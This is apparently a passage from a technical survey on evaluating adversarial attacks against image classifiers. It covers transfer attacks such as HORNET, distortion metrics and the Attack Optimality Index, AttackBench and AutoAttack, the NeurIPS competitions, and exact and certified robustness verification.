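### Small perturbations that transfer

An attacker can make fewer queries to the target by running most of the search on a substitute network. However, images produced by a minimum-norm attack on the substitute almost always fail against the target if submitted unchanged. Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *HORNET*, ran six minimum-norm attacks, including DeepFool, FAB and FMN, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network under the $L_\infty$ norm. All six fooled that network every time, but the same images fooled each of four defended networks at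 most 5.6% of the time.

HORNET instead runs a fixed-budget attack on the substitute, because such attacks aim for a confident mistake, which is more likely to carry over to the target. It submits the result to the target and doubles the budget until the target makes an error, then uses binary search to find a smaller budget that still works. For example, if the budget starts at 1/255 and the target first makes an error at 8/255, that takes four queries. Two more might show that 6/255 is too small and 7/255 is enough. The default limit is 20 queries per image, but in Wu and colleagues' tests the improvement levelled off after five to seven.

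With PGD as the fixed-budget attack, HORNET fooled the same four networks 98.1% of the time on average. The comparison somewhat favors HORNET, since the minimum-norm attacks could not query the target or enlarge their perturbations. An earlier method that did query the target, raising PGD's budget in steps of 0.02 up to 0.3, reached 75.2%.

HORNET needs few queries because it never explores the target's decision boundary. Each query only tests whether one image succeeds against the target, and each new budget requires a complete attack on the substitute. The result is the smallest budget tried at which an image made on the substitute succeeded, which may be well above the target's true minimum. Binary search also assumes that if one budget works, every larger one does too. That assumption can fail because the attack produces a different image for each budget.

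Choosing better substitutes helps more than making more queries. With a single undefended substitute and APGD under $L_\infty$, HORNET succeeded on 70.2% of images against a network protected by randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the image. It succeeded on 53.9% against a network designed to clean images before classifying them. When Wu and colleagues attacked several substitutes and kept the smallest perturbation that transferred, the rates rose to 96.4% and 98.4%, respectively.

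## Comparing attacks by the distortion they need

Every attack described so far can return a distance for each image. To rank attacks by those distances, researchers also have to choose a unit, a type of average, a way of counting failures and sometimes a budget. Each of these choices can change which attack ranks first.

### Units

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most papers on attacks use a 0–1 scale. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Changing every value by one level gives an $L_2$ norm of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388, on the 0–255 scale and 388/255, or 1.52, on the 0–1 scale. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change per value, which here is 1 level. If the scale isn't stated, a reported distortion of 1.5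 for an image of this size could be a root-mean-square change of about one level (on the 0–1 scale) or one 255 times smaller (on the 0–255 scale).

Image size also affects the $L_2$ norm. Some ImageNet classifiers take pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and changing every value of such a picture by one level gives an $L_2$ norm of 2.03 instead of 1.52. The change per value is still one level, so it is more useful for comparing pictures of different sizes. The $L_\infty$ norm does not depend on image size.

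Many programs also standardise the values before passing them to the network, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 (0.031) in the picture becomes 0.125 at the network's input, so distortion measured there is four times as large.

### Means, medians and failures

Suppose two attacks run on the same five images. Attack A needs a distortion of 0.2 on four of them and 2.0 on the fifth. Attack B needs 0.4 on all five.

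| Summary | Attack A | Attack B | Attack ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distortion | 0.56 | 0.40 | B |
| Median distortion | 0.20 | 0.40 | A |
| Success rate at a budget of 0.3 | 80% | 0% | A |
| Success rate at a budget of 0.5 | 80% | 100% | B |

If A failed on the fifth image instead of returning a perturbation of 2.0, it would be a worse attack. But averaging only over successes would lower its mean from 0.56 to 0.20, and it would rank ahead of B.

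An attack can have a lower mean distortion than another yet succeed on fewer images within a given distortion budget. Zhang and colleagues average only over successes, because a failed attack has no distortion to measure, and report the success rate next to the mean. On CIFAR-10, they tested two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, each with 100 iterations in total. With five penalty weights and 20 iterations for each, it succeeded on 99% of images with a mean $L_2$ distortion of 0.56. With a single weight and 100 iterations, it succeeded on 87% with a mean of 0.38. Within a budget of 0.7, however, the second version succeeded on only 76% of images, compared with 81% for the first.

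In their tests on an MNIST network trained to resist DDN, the attack improved with more iterations even though its mean distortion rose. The mean was 1.68 with 20 iterations and 2.38 with 100, but the shorter run succeeded on only 29% of images, while the longer one succeeded on all of them. The share of images flipped within a distortion of 2 rose from 20% to 32%.

One remedy is to count each failure as an infinite distance and report the median, as *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) does. The median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images. It is also the budget at which the network's accuracy falls to 50%, so nobody has to choose a budget in advance. However, the median doesn't reflect how well the attack does on the harder half of the images, so Attack A could fail on two of the five and still have a median of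 0.2.

Comparisons also need a rule for images that the network already misclassifies. The MNIST paper counts their distances as zero, while Zhang and colleagues leave them out. If a network misclassifies 40% of ordinary images and these count as zero, the median over all images is the distance within which the attack succeeds on only a sixth of the others. Two papers could therefore report very different medians for the same attack on the same network.

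A plain mean of distortion over several networks mostly reflects the networks with the largest distortions. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses the geometric mean instead, so halving the distortion on one network changes the average by the same factor whether that network is fragile or robust.

Comparing attacks at a fixed budget avoids averages, but the choice of budget can reverse the ranking, as it did for A and B. Croce and Hein found a real case on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. With 100 random starts for each attack and a budget of 2/255, PGD left 65.5% of images correctly classified and FAB left 65.7%. At 10/255, PGD left 22.4% and FAB left only 14.4%. DeepFool was weaker than a single run of PGD at the smaller budget (66.8% against 65.5%) but stronger at the larger one (24.5% against 25.8%).

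The choice of network can make a comparison meaningless even when the budget is reasonable. Researchers have long tested new attacks on a few public networks, including the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry's group. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that the best and second-best attacks on that network differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three of the 10,000 test images.

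### Curves and the area under them

The success curve keeps the information that a single number loses. Let $d_a(x)$ be the distance that attack $a$ finds for image $x$, with zero for an image that the network already misclassifies and infinity for a failure. For $N$ images, the success curve and the robustness curve are

$$S_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : d_a(x) \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \rho_a(\varepsilon) = 1 - S_a(\varepsilon).$$

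Attack A's robustness curve drops from 100% to 20% at a budget of 0.2 and to zero at 2.0. Attack B's curve stays at 100% up to 0.4 and then drops straight to zero. The curves cross at 0.4, so A ranks as the stronger attack at a budget of 0.3 and B does at 0.5.

To rank attacks by the whole curve, researchers measure the area under it up to some cut-off $\varepsilon_0$. A stronger attack lowers accuracy sooner and leaves a smaller area. Each image adds $1/N$ to the height of the curve until the budget reaches its distance, so

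$$\int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min\big(d_a(x),\, \varepsilon_0\big).$$

The area is therefore the mean distance, with any distance above the cut-off counted as equal to the cut-off. With a cut-off of 2, the areas for A and B are 0.56 and 0.40, the same as their ordinary means. With a cut-off of 0.4, they are 0.24 and 0.40. The areas are equal at a cut-off of 1.2, and below that A's is smaller.

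Using the area therefore means choosing a cut-off instead of a budget. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares defences this way on CIFAR-10, with cut-offs of 16 and 30 levels out of 255. Its authors consider changes beyond 16 visible, and think that beyond 30 a person could no longer recognise the object.

### The Attack Optimality Index

Areas are hard to compare between networks. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the area depends on how accurate the network was before any attack. The curve for a network that misclassifies half of all ordinary images starts at 50%, which reduces the area for every attack.

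The AttackBench project dealt with this by comparing each attack with the attack frontier, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool finds for each image. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting score the Attack Optimality Index, or AOI. Let $R_a$ be the area under attack $a$'s robustness curve and $R_*$ the area under the frontier's. The cut-off for both is $\varepsilon_{\min}$, the budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. Then

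$$\text{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - R_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - R_*}.$$

The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds within the cut-off. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack whose curve matches the frontier curve scores 1.

For attacks A and B, the frontier takes 0.2 from A on four images and 0.4 from B on the fifth. The cut-off is 0.4, the frontier's area is (4 × 0.2 + 0.4)/5 = 0.24, and the full rectangle has an area of 0.4. This gives

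$$\text{AOI}(A) = \frac{0.4 - 0.24}{0.4 - 0.24} = 1, \qquad \text{AOI}(B) = \frac{0.4 - 0.4}{0.4 - 0.24} = 0.$$

A gets a perfect score although it needed five times as much distortion as B on the fifth image. The integration stops at 0.4, so a distance of 2.0, 20 or infinity for that image would give the same score. This example is an exception to Cinà and colleagues' statement that an attack with a score of 1 has found the smallest perturbation for every image.

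The hardest image in the set determines the cut-off, so adding one hard image can reverse the ranking. If we add a sixth image on which both attacks need 4.0, the cut-off moves from 0.4 to 4.0 and A's miss now counts in full. The scores become 0.91 for A and 0.96 for B, which reverses the ranking even though neither attack has improved relative to the other. The longer range also pushes both scores towards 1. With thousands of images, a single one rarely matters so much, but small differences between scores above 95% still need to be interpreted with caution.

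### AttackBench

Before AttackBench, researchers who proposed a new attack usually ran their own comparisons, with their own choice of networks, measures and number of iterations. AttackBench, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in the same way. The implementations came from six software libraries and from the attacks' creators. The tests used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some of them defended, with the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet pictures.

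Each attack had at most 2,000 queries per image. Counting iterations would have been less fair, since one iteration takes two queries in some attacks and many more in others. To enforce the limit without editing the attacks' code, Cinà and colleagues wrapped each network in a program that counts forward and backward passes. Once an attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but gets no new information. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial image found, because some implementations return the last image instead of the closest.

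To get distances from fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark searches for the smallest distortion budget at which the attack succeeds. The search splits the 2,000 queries across ten runs, about 200 each.

The final score is the AOI averaged over the networks for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Norm | Best attack | Second | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | sigma-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
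| $L_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD in another library, 25.6% |
| $L_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | an early iterative attack, 22.6% |
| $L_\infty$ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Brendel–Bethge, 32.0% |

PDPGD is a penalty method that adjusts the penalty's weight during the run. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. Sigma-zero, DDN and targeted APGD came first again on ImageNet under their respective norms, while APGD beat PDPGD under $L_1$, 98% to 97.3%.

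The strong results for APGD are the most surprising, because it is a fixed-budget attack. It matched attacks designed to find small perturbations even though it split its queries over ten budgets. However, it was slower. Under $L_1$ on CIFAR-10, APGD took about 890 seconds and PDPGD took 280, even though APGD used fewer queries, so an equal query limit does not mean equal running time.

The query limit also favours attacks that converge quickly. Cinà and colleagues had to run fewer iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack and shorten its search for a penalty weight to fit it into 2,000 queries. The ranking is a good guide for someone with limited computation, but a slow attack might do better with more queries.

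Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. On CIFAR-10 under $L_1$, APGD scored 90.9% with the original code and 26% with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Toolbox version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% under $L_2$ and 39.1% under $L_\infty$, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The original code uses cross-entropy, which has flat gradients, and AdvLib uses a loss based on differences of logits.

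Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors. The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every starting image is already misclassified. One library's version of DeepFool fails on certain labels when it processes images in batches, and another library's version of FMN crashes under $L_0$. With no limit on distortion, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class. Yet the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under $L_1$, which reflects a problem with the attack or its starting procedure and is not evidence that the networks are robust.

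A researcher who compares a new attack with a faulty copy of an old one will overstate the improvement.

### Attack ensembles and AutoAttack

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, which means that each one missed smaller perturbations that others found. Combining attacks is the obvious response, and AutoAttack has done this for a single budget since 2020. Its four attacks, in order, are:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
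2. APGD with a loss that compares differences of logits and is unaffected by multiplying them all by the same number.
3. A targeted version of FAB.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack runs each of its attacks only on the images where the earlier ones failed. It has no settings to tune, which removes a common source of weak tests.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that estimate the whole robustness curve instead. They started from the pool of seven minimum-norm attacks described in the previous section and recorded how the distances shrank as each run used more queries, up to 1,000 per run. They then divided a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries among the runs, at each step assigning more queries to the run where they would raise the average AOI most per query. Under $L_0$, sigma-zero and its restarts received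 3,200 of the first 4,000 queries, as did APGD-min under $L_\infty$.

The procedure used 17 defended networks to choose the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues then tested them on 13 other networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The table gives the number of these networks on which an ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | AOI, 4,000 queries | AOI, 12,000 queries | Accuracy at the standard budget, 12,000 queries |
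|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| $L_2$ | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| $L_\infty$ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack was clearest under $L_2$. At the standard budget, they lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, and they reduced one ImageNet network's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under $L_\infty$, the norm researchers study most, AutoAttack was still stronger at the standard budgets, by an average of 0.2 points.

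The AOI comparison under $L_\infty$ is also close. The ensembles averaged 99.6% and AutoAttack 99.2%, but AutoAttack's curve is only approximate. Where the true curve falls below the straight lines between the ten measured points, the estimate is too high, which lowers AutoAttack's score. However, each point required a separate run. One run under $L_\infty$ used between 192 and 6,691 queries depending on the network, since it stops early on images whose classification is easy to change. An ensemble needs 12,000 queries for the entire curve.

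The pool contains only attacks that use gradients, so the ensembles lack the partial protection against misleading gradients that AutoAttack gets from its random search. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles cannot reliably test networks with such gradients, and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

### Where the customary budgets come from

The standard $L_\infty$ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took both from earlier literature for RobustBench. The principle is that no perturbation within the budget should change the true label, but they do not derive either number from it or explain why the ImageNet budget is smaller. One reason might be that many small changes can add up, and an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture.

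Later papers mostly follow the convention. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training networks to resist attacks, uses 8/255 for most of its datasets because previous work did. It lowers the budget to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering the true class.

For $L_2$ there is at least a rule of thumb. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) calls 0.5 a relatively standard budget for CIFAR-10 and scales it roughly with the square root of the number of values, which keeps the change per value constant. Applying the same idea to every norm gives the last column below, for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels:

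| Norm | CIFAR-10 budget | ImageNet budget | ImageNet budget with the same change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 12 | 40 | 588 |
| $L_2$ | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |

Only the $L_2$ budgets roughly follow the rule. The $L_1$ budget for CIFAR-10 allows an average change of one level per value, while the $L_1$ budget for ImageNet allows about a fifteenth of a level. A 60% success rate at the standard budget therefore means something different for each norm and dataset.

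For comparing attacks, it can make more sense to choose a budget to suit each network. If attacks succeed on almost every image, or almost none, a good attack and a mediocre one look the same. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) chooses two $L_1$ budgets for each defended network to keep the success rate away from both extremes. The budgets are 4 and 12 for two of its CIFAR-10 networks, and 20 and 255 for an ImageNet network.

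### One budget or the whole curve

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a single budget. One argument for this is that earlier results were unreliable. Authors tested their own defences, often with weak or badly tuned attacks, and almost all of the networks had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the original papers had reported. In one case, accuracy was 18.5% instead of the reported 52.4%. Because the organisers run one fixed test themselves, authors cannot choose a budget or attack that favours their defence.

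A fixed budget also defines a clear task. If every perturbation within 8/255 leaves the true label unchanged, a good classifier should classify all of those images correctly. It is less obvious what it should do with larger changes. Most defences train on perturbations of a particular size and norm, and Croce and colleagues think it is fair to test a network under the conditions its developers trained it for. They criticise an earlier benchmark for using other conditions and excessively large perturbations.

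To keep the test reliable, RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients, make random decisions or run an optimisation each time they classify an image. It also accepts results from stronger attacks, because the test can overestimate a network's accuracy. On the network with 18.5% accuracy, for example, Square Attack found many adversarial images that the gradient attacks had missed, which suggested that the gradients were misleading. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks.

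The main objection is that the ranking depends on the budget. Scionis and colleagues repeated AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets. Under $L_2$, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places across these budgets, and under $L_\infty$ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable. Near a budget of zero, the ranking reflects ordinary accuracy, and at very large budgets every network's accuracy is close to zero, so small differences determine the order.

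The ranking of two networks can also change in the middle of the range. At the standard $L_2$ budget of 0.5, AutoAttack left one CIFAR-10 network with 71.1% accuracy and another with 58.9%, but at larger budgets the second network had the higher accuracy. The first network's training used only $L_\infty$ perturbations, while the second's used $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ perturbations together.

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), a counterpart to the AOI. For each image, they use the 12,000-query ensemble to measure the largest distance that any network in the set withstands. The curve of these distances is the defence frontier, and a network's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Under $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, the top network has a DOI of 87.7%, ahead of two others at 83.8% and 83.7%. Ranked by accuracy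 at 8/255, it would be third, with 66.5% against 67.8% for both of the others. It ranks 13th, 14th and 16th under $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$.

The DOI only partly avoids the choice of a budget. The area gives equal weight to equal intervals of distortion, up to the point where the last image flips on the most robust network. That range can include perturbations so large that a person would no longer agree with the original label, and good results there can offset worse results at 8/255. The index also depends on which networks are in the set, so adding a stronger one can lower the others' scores. Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their set for this reason.

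The curve itself is harder to object to, because readers can choose their own distortion limit. AutoAttack is still the slightly stronger test for a ranking at 8/255 under $L_\infty$.

### Two contests with opposite rules

Two contests at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, had rules based on the two kinds of attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the first, which Google Brain organised in 2017. For each batch of 100 photographs, the organisers drew an $L_\infty$ budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels out of 255 and gave it to the attack. They then projected any images that exceeded the budget back into it. An attack scored one point each time a defence misclassified one of its images. A successful perturbation of one level scored the same as one that used the whole budget, so entrants had no reason to keep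 distortion below the budget.

Attacks in this contest could not query the defences and had to produce images likely to fool any classifier. Without queries, it is hard to know how small a perturbation can be. An entrant in a later contest, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), tried to estimate this by holding back some of its own classifiers and raising the budget until those classifiers gave the true class a low probability.

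*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) set the opposite task a year later. Attacks had to find the smallest $L_2$ perturbation for 64-by-64-pixel images, and could query each defence up to 1,000 times per image, seeing only the label. An attack's score was its median distance over all images and the five best defences, with lower scores better. For each defence, the smallest distance that any of the five best attacks found for each image formed an attack frontier, and the defence's score was the median of those distances.

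| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the attack | Fool as many defences as possible within a budget | Find the smallest perturbation |
| Norm | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ |
| Queries to the defence | None | 1,000 per image, labels only |
| Attack's score | Share of successes | Median distance |
| A failed attack | No points | Counts as the distance to a uniform grey image |

The rule for scoring failures makes sense only if the final score is a median. A failure counts as the distance from the original to a mid-grey image, which can be as much as 55 on the 0–1 scale for images of this size, so a few failures would dominate a mean. Brendel and colleagues chose the median to limit the effect of outliers. With the five images from earlier, attack A would win the 2018 contest, even if it failed on the fifth image. Under the 2017 scoring, with budgets in the same norm, A would win at a budget of 0.3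 and B at 0.5.

The 2017 results also depended on how the organisers combined scores from different opponents. They ranked entries by average score and later calculated each entry's worst score against any single opponent. The winning defence classified 95.3% of adversarial images correctly on average, but only 11.8% of those from the attack that was most effective against it. The defence with the highest worst-case score, 53.6%, had finished 24th. Among the untargeted attacks, the winner averaged 78.2% but scored 13.6% against its toughest opponent, while the runner-up averaged 77.7% and scored 34.1% against its toughest.

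The 2018 rules brought the scoring of defences closer to a worst case by taking the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, though they used only five attacks. *Guessing Smart* (2018), whose attack came second in the targeted track, argues that with more than 60 teams competing, the five best defences were a fair sample of the state of the art. Published figures can use a different measure from the contest's. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the defence that won in 2018 and gives its lead over the runner-up as 11.41% in mean distance, although the contest scored the median.

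## How far the best attacks are from the true minimum

The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so large distances may mean that a network is robust, or only that the attacks work badly on it. Running more attacks can lower this bound but can't show how much lower it could go. Showing that requires a proof that the network gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of the original.

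### Exact verification

Finding such a proof is a finite problem for networks that use ReLU (rectified linear) units. A ReLU outputs $y = \max(z, 0)$, so it leaves a positive input $z$ unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The rest of the network is typically linear. If we knew the sign of every ReLU's input, the whole network would be linear, and a computer could quickly find the nearest misclassified image. But if the signs are unknown for $k$ units, there are up to $2^k$ combinations.

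Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided ReLU a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If the input always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the ReLU is equivalent to

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $l = -2$, $u = 3$ and $z = 1$, the constraints force $y = 1$ when $a = 1$ and rule out $a = 0$, which would require $y$ to be at least 1 and at most 0. The method adds the pixel limits and the condition that a wrong class gets the highest score, and a solver then searches for the smallest perturbation that satisfies all the constraints.

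The solver can rule out combinations without trying each one. It first lets each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the minimum distance. If this bound is larger than the distance of an adversarial image it has already found, it discards the whole group of combinations. Otherwise it fixes one $a$ at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the procedure for each case.

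Finding the true minimum can still take exponentially long. Marro and Lombardi proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial image within a given budget is NP-complete. In practice, the time depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the total number. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks that had the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. One averaged 121 undecided ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, of which only about 1,900 were undecided, but it misclassified 73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

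### Attacks against exact minima

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far the Carlini–Wagner attack's distortion was from the true minimum. They used Reluplex, a solver that either finds an adversarial image within a given distance or proves that none exists. Starting from the attack's result, they ran a binary search until they knew the minimum to within 0.001. The network had 72 hidden units and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They took ten images and targeted each of the nine wrong digits for every image, which gave 90 cases per norm.

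Under $L_\infty$, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 and the mean true minimum was 0.038. The true minimum was smaller than the attack's distance by an average of 11.6% per case, but by 30% or 40% in many cases. The 52 cases that timed out were probably not a random selection. The attack's mean distance over all 90 cases was 0.063, so it must have been about 0.078 in those 52. The gap between the attack's distance and the true minimum is unknown for these cases.

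The large gaps occurred because gradient descent started in the wrong direction and ended at a poor local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting image slightly towards the true solution, gradient descent found it. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much, which suggests that attacks relying on random restarts will struggle to close these gaps.

They also tested adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, the mean minimum distortion rose from 0.039 to 0.165. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, because no future attack can succeed with less distortion in those cases. But the minimum fell in seven of the 35 cases.

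Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results at fixed budgets. The four MNIST networks below have the same design, and each was trained to resist the budget in its row:

| $L_\infty$ budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

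PGD flipped 89% of the vulnerable images that the network had classified correctly at a budget of 0.1, but only 57% at 0.4. It missed most often when an image's true minimum was just below the budget, presumably because few starting points lead to an adversarial image in that case. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could look robust to PGD if its training pushed many minima to just below the budget.

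Marro and Lombardi compared distances instead of success rates, using about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained nine networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, some of them adversarially. For each image, they kept the smallest $L_\infty$ distance found by seven methods: Carlini–Wagner, Brendel–Bethge, DeepFool, PGD, a similar iterative attack, a single gradient step and random noise. They then used a mixed-integer solver to search for the true minimum.

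The attack pool's mean distance was 4.09% above the true mean on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. For 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, the pool's distance was within 1/255 of the true minimum. A faster set of runs gave 4.65% and 2.04%, so more computation hardly helped. The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours.

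These gaps are smaller than the 11.6% for a single attack, although the networks differ and Marro and Lombardi counted any wrong label as a success. They also left out the images for which the solver could not establish the minimum, which were 12% of the images on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were weak, with at most 56% accuracy on ordinary images. The results are good evidence that a varied pool of attacks comes close to the minimum on small networks under $L_\infty$, but they don't show this for large networks.

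### Certified lower bounds

When exact verification is too slow, a verifier can instead prove that the label never changes within some distance of the image. The crudest method bounds how fast the margin, the correct class's lead over another class, can fall. If the lead is 1 and no perturbation can lower it by more than 5 per unit of distance, the decision boundary is at least 0.2 away. This method is exact for a linear classifier. For a deep network, the simplest bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input. The product is usually far too large, which makes the proven distance far too small.

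Bound propagation computes the range of every unit's input over all images within the budget and encloses each ReLU whose input could be negative or positive between straight lines. This gives a linear lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each wrong class. If the bound is positive for every wrong class, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The bound is loose because the lines only approximate the ReLU. For example, if a ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 3, the upper line allows an output of 1.2 at an input of zero, where the real output is zero. These errors build up from layer to layer.

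If a verifier certifies that an image is safe up to a distortion of 0.05 and an attack succeeds at 0.10, the true minimum lies between the two. For a test set at one distortion budget, the true robust accuracy lies between the share of images that the verifier certifies and the share still classified correctly after the attack.

A wide interval could be due to either a weak attack or a weak verifier. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified bound under $L_\infty$ was less than half the true minimum. In another of their tests, the true error at a budget of 0.1 lay between 14.4% and 30.8%. After they set most of that network's weights to zero, it was much easier to verify, and the interval shrank to between 15.0% and 18.3%. The ordinary error rose by only 0.04 percentage points.

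### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The $L_2$ norm has been especially difficult for bound propagation, because many verifiers track a separate range for each value. The smallest box around a ball in $n$ dimensions extends $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the center as the ball does, which is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. A 2025 method, SDP-CROWN, used ellipsoids as well as boxes, but their axes had to line up with the coordinates. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also track how a layer's weights rotate and stretch the ball. They combine this with branch and bound, which splits ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative into those two cases.

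| Network and $L_2$ budget | Certified, 2025 method | Certified, new method | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.25 | 33% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 34.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 32/255 | 9% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained to limit stretching, 24/255 | 42.5% | 45.5% | 47% |

In the third row, 14.5% of the images are still undecided, compared with 54.5% before. Since the attack results are the same in both cases, the verifier caused most of the earlier gap. However, the budgets are small, since 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the customary $L_2$ budget for CIFAR-10.

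Verifiers now handle some much larger networks, but often on easier questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The largest image classifier had 138 million parameters but was used in only 18 tasks, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel. The two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had only about 70,000 parameters each, and their tasks used a perturbation budget of 1/255.

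The competition's hardest image tasks came from six convolutional networks trained to make proofs easier. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided. For one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it certified 35.5% of images and left 1.3% undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. For a wider network at 2/255, the true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

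Narrow intervals are thus available mainly for networks whose accuracy was reduced to get them. Two of the six networks are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and both classify at most 58% of unaltered images correctly.

Even exact results depend on a computer's finite precision. The nearest adversarial image lies on the decision boundary, where a tiny rounding error in the network's calculations can change the label. Ladner and colleagues therefore rechecked every adversarial image in one fixed software environment. They accepted outputs that missed the required condition by up to 0.0001, but did not count these near misses as disproving another tool's proof.

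### What theory predicts

Theorists have asked how small the minimum should be for a typical network. Start with a linear classifier for two classes whose $n$ weights are random. Its boundary lies $|w \cdot x| / \lVert w\rVert_2$ away from the image $x$. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given image, so this distance is usually about

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

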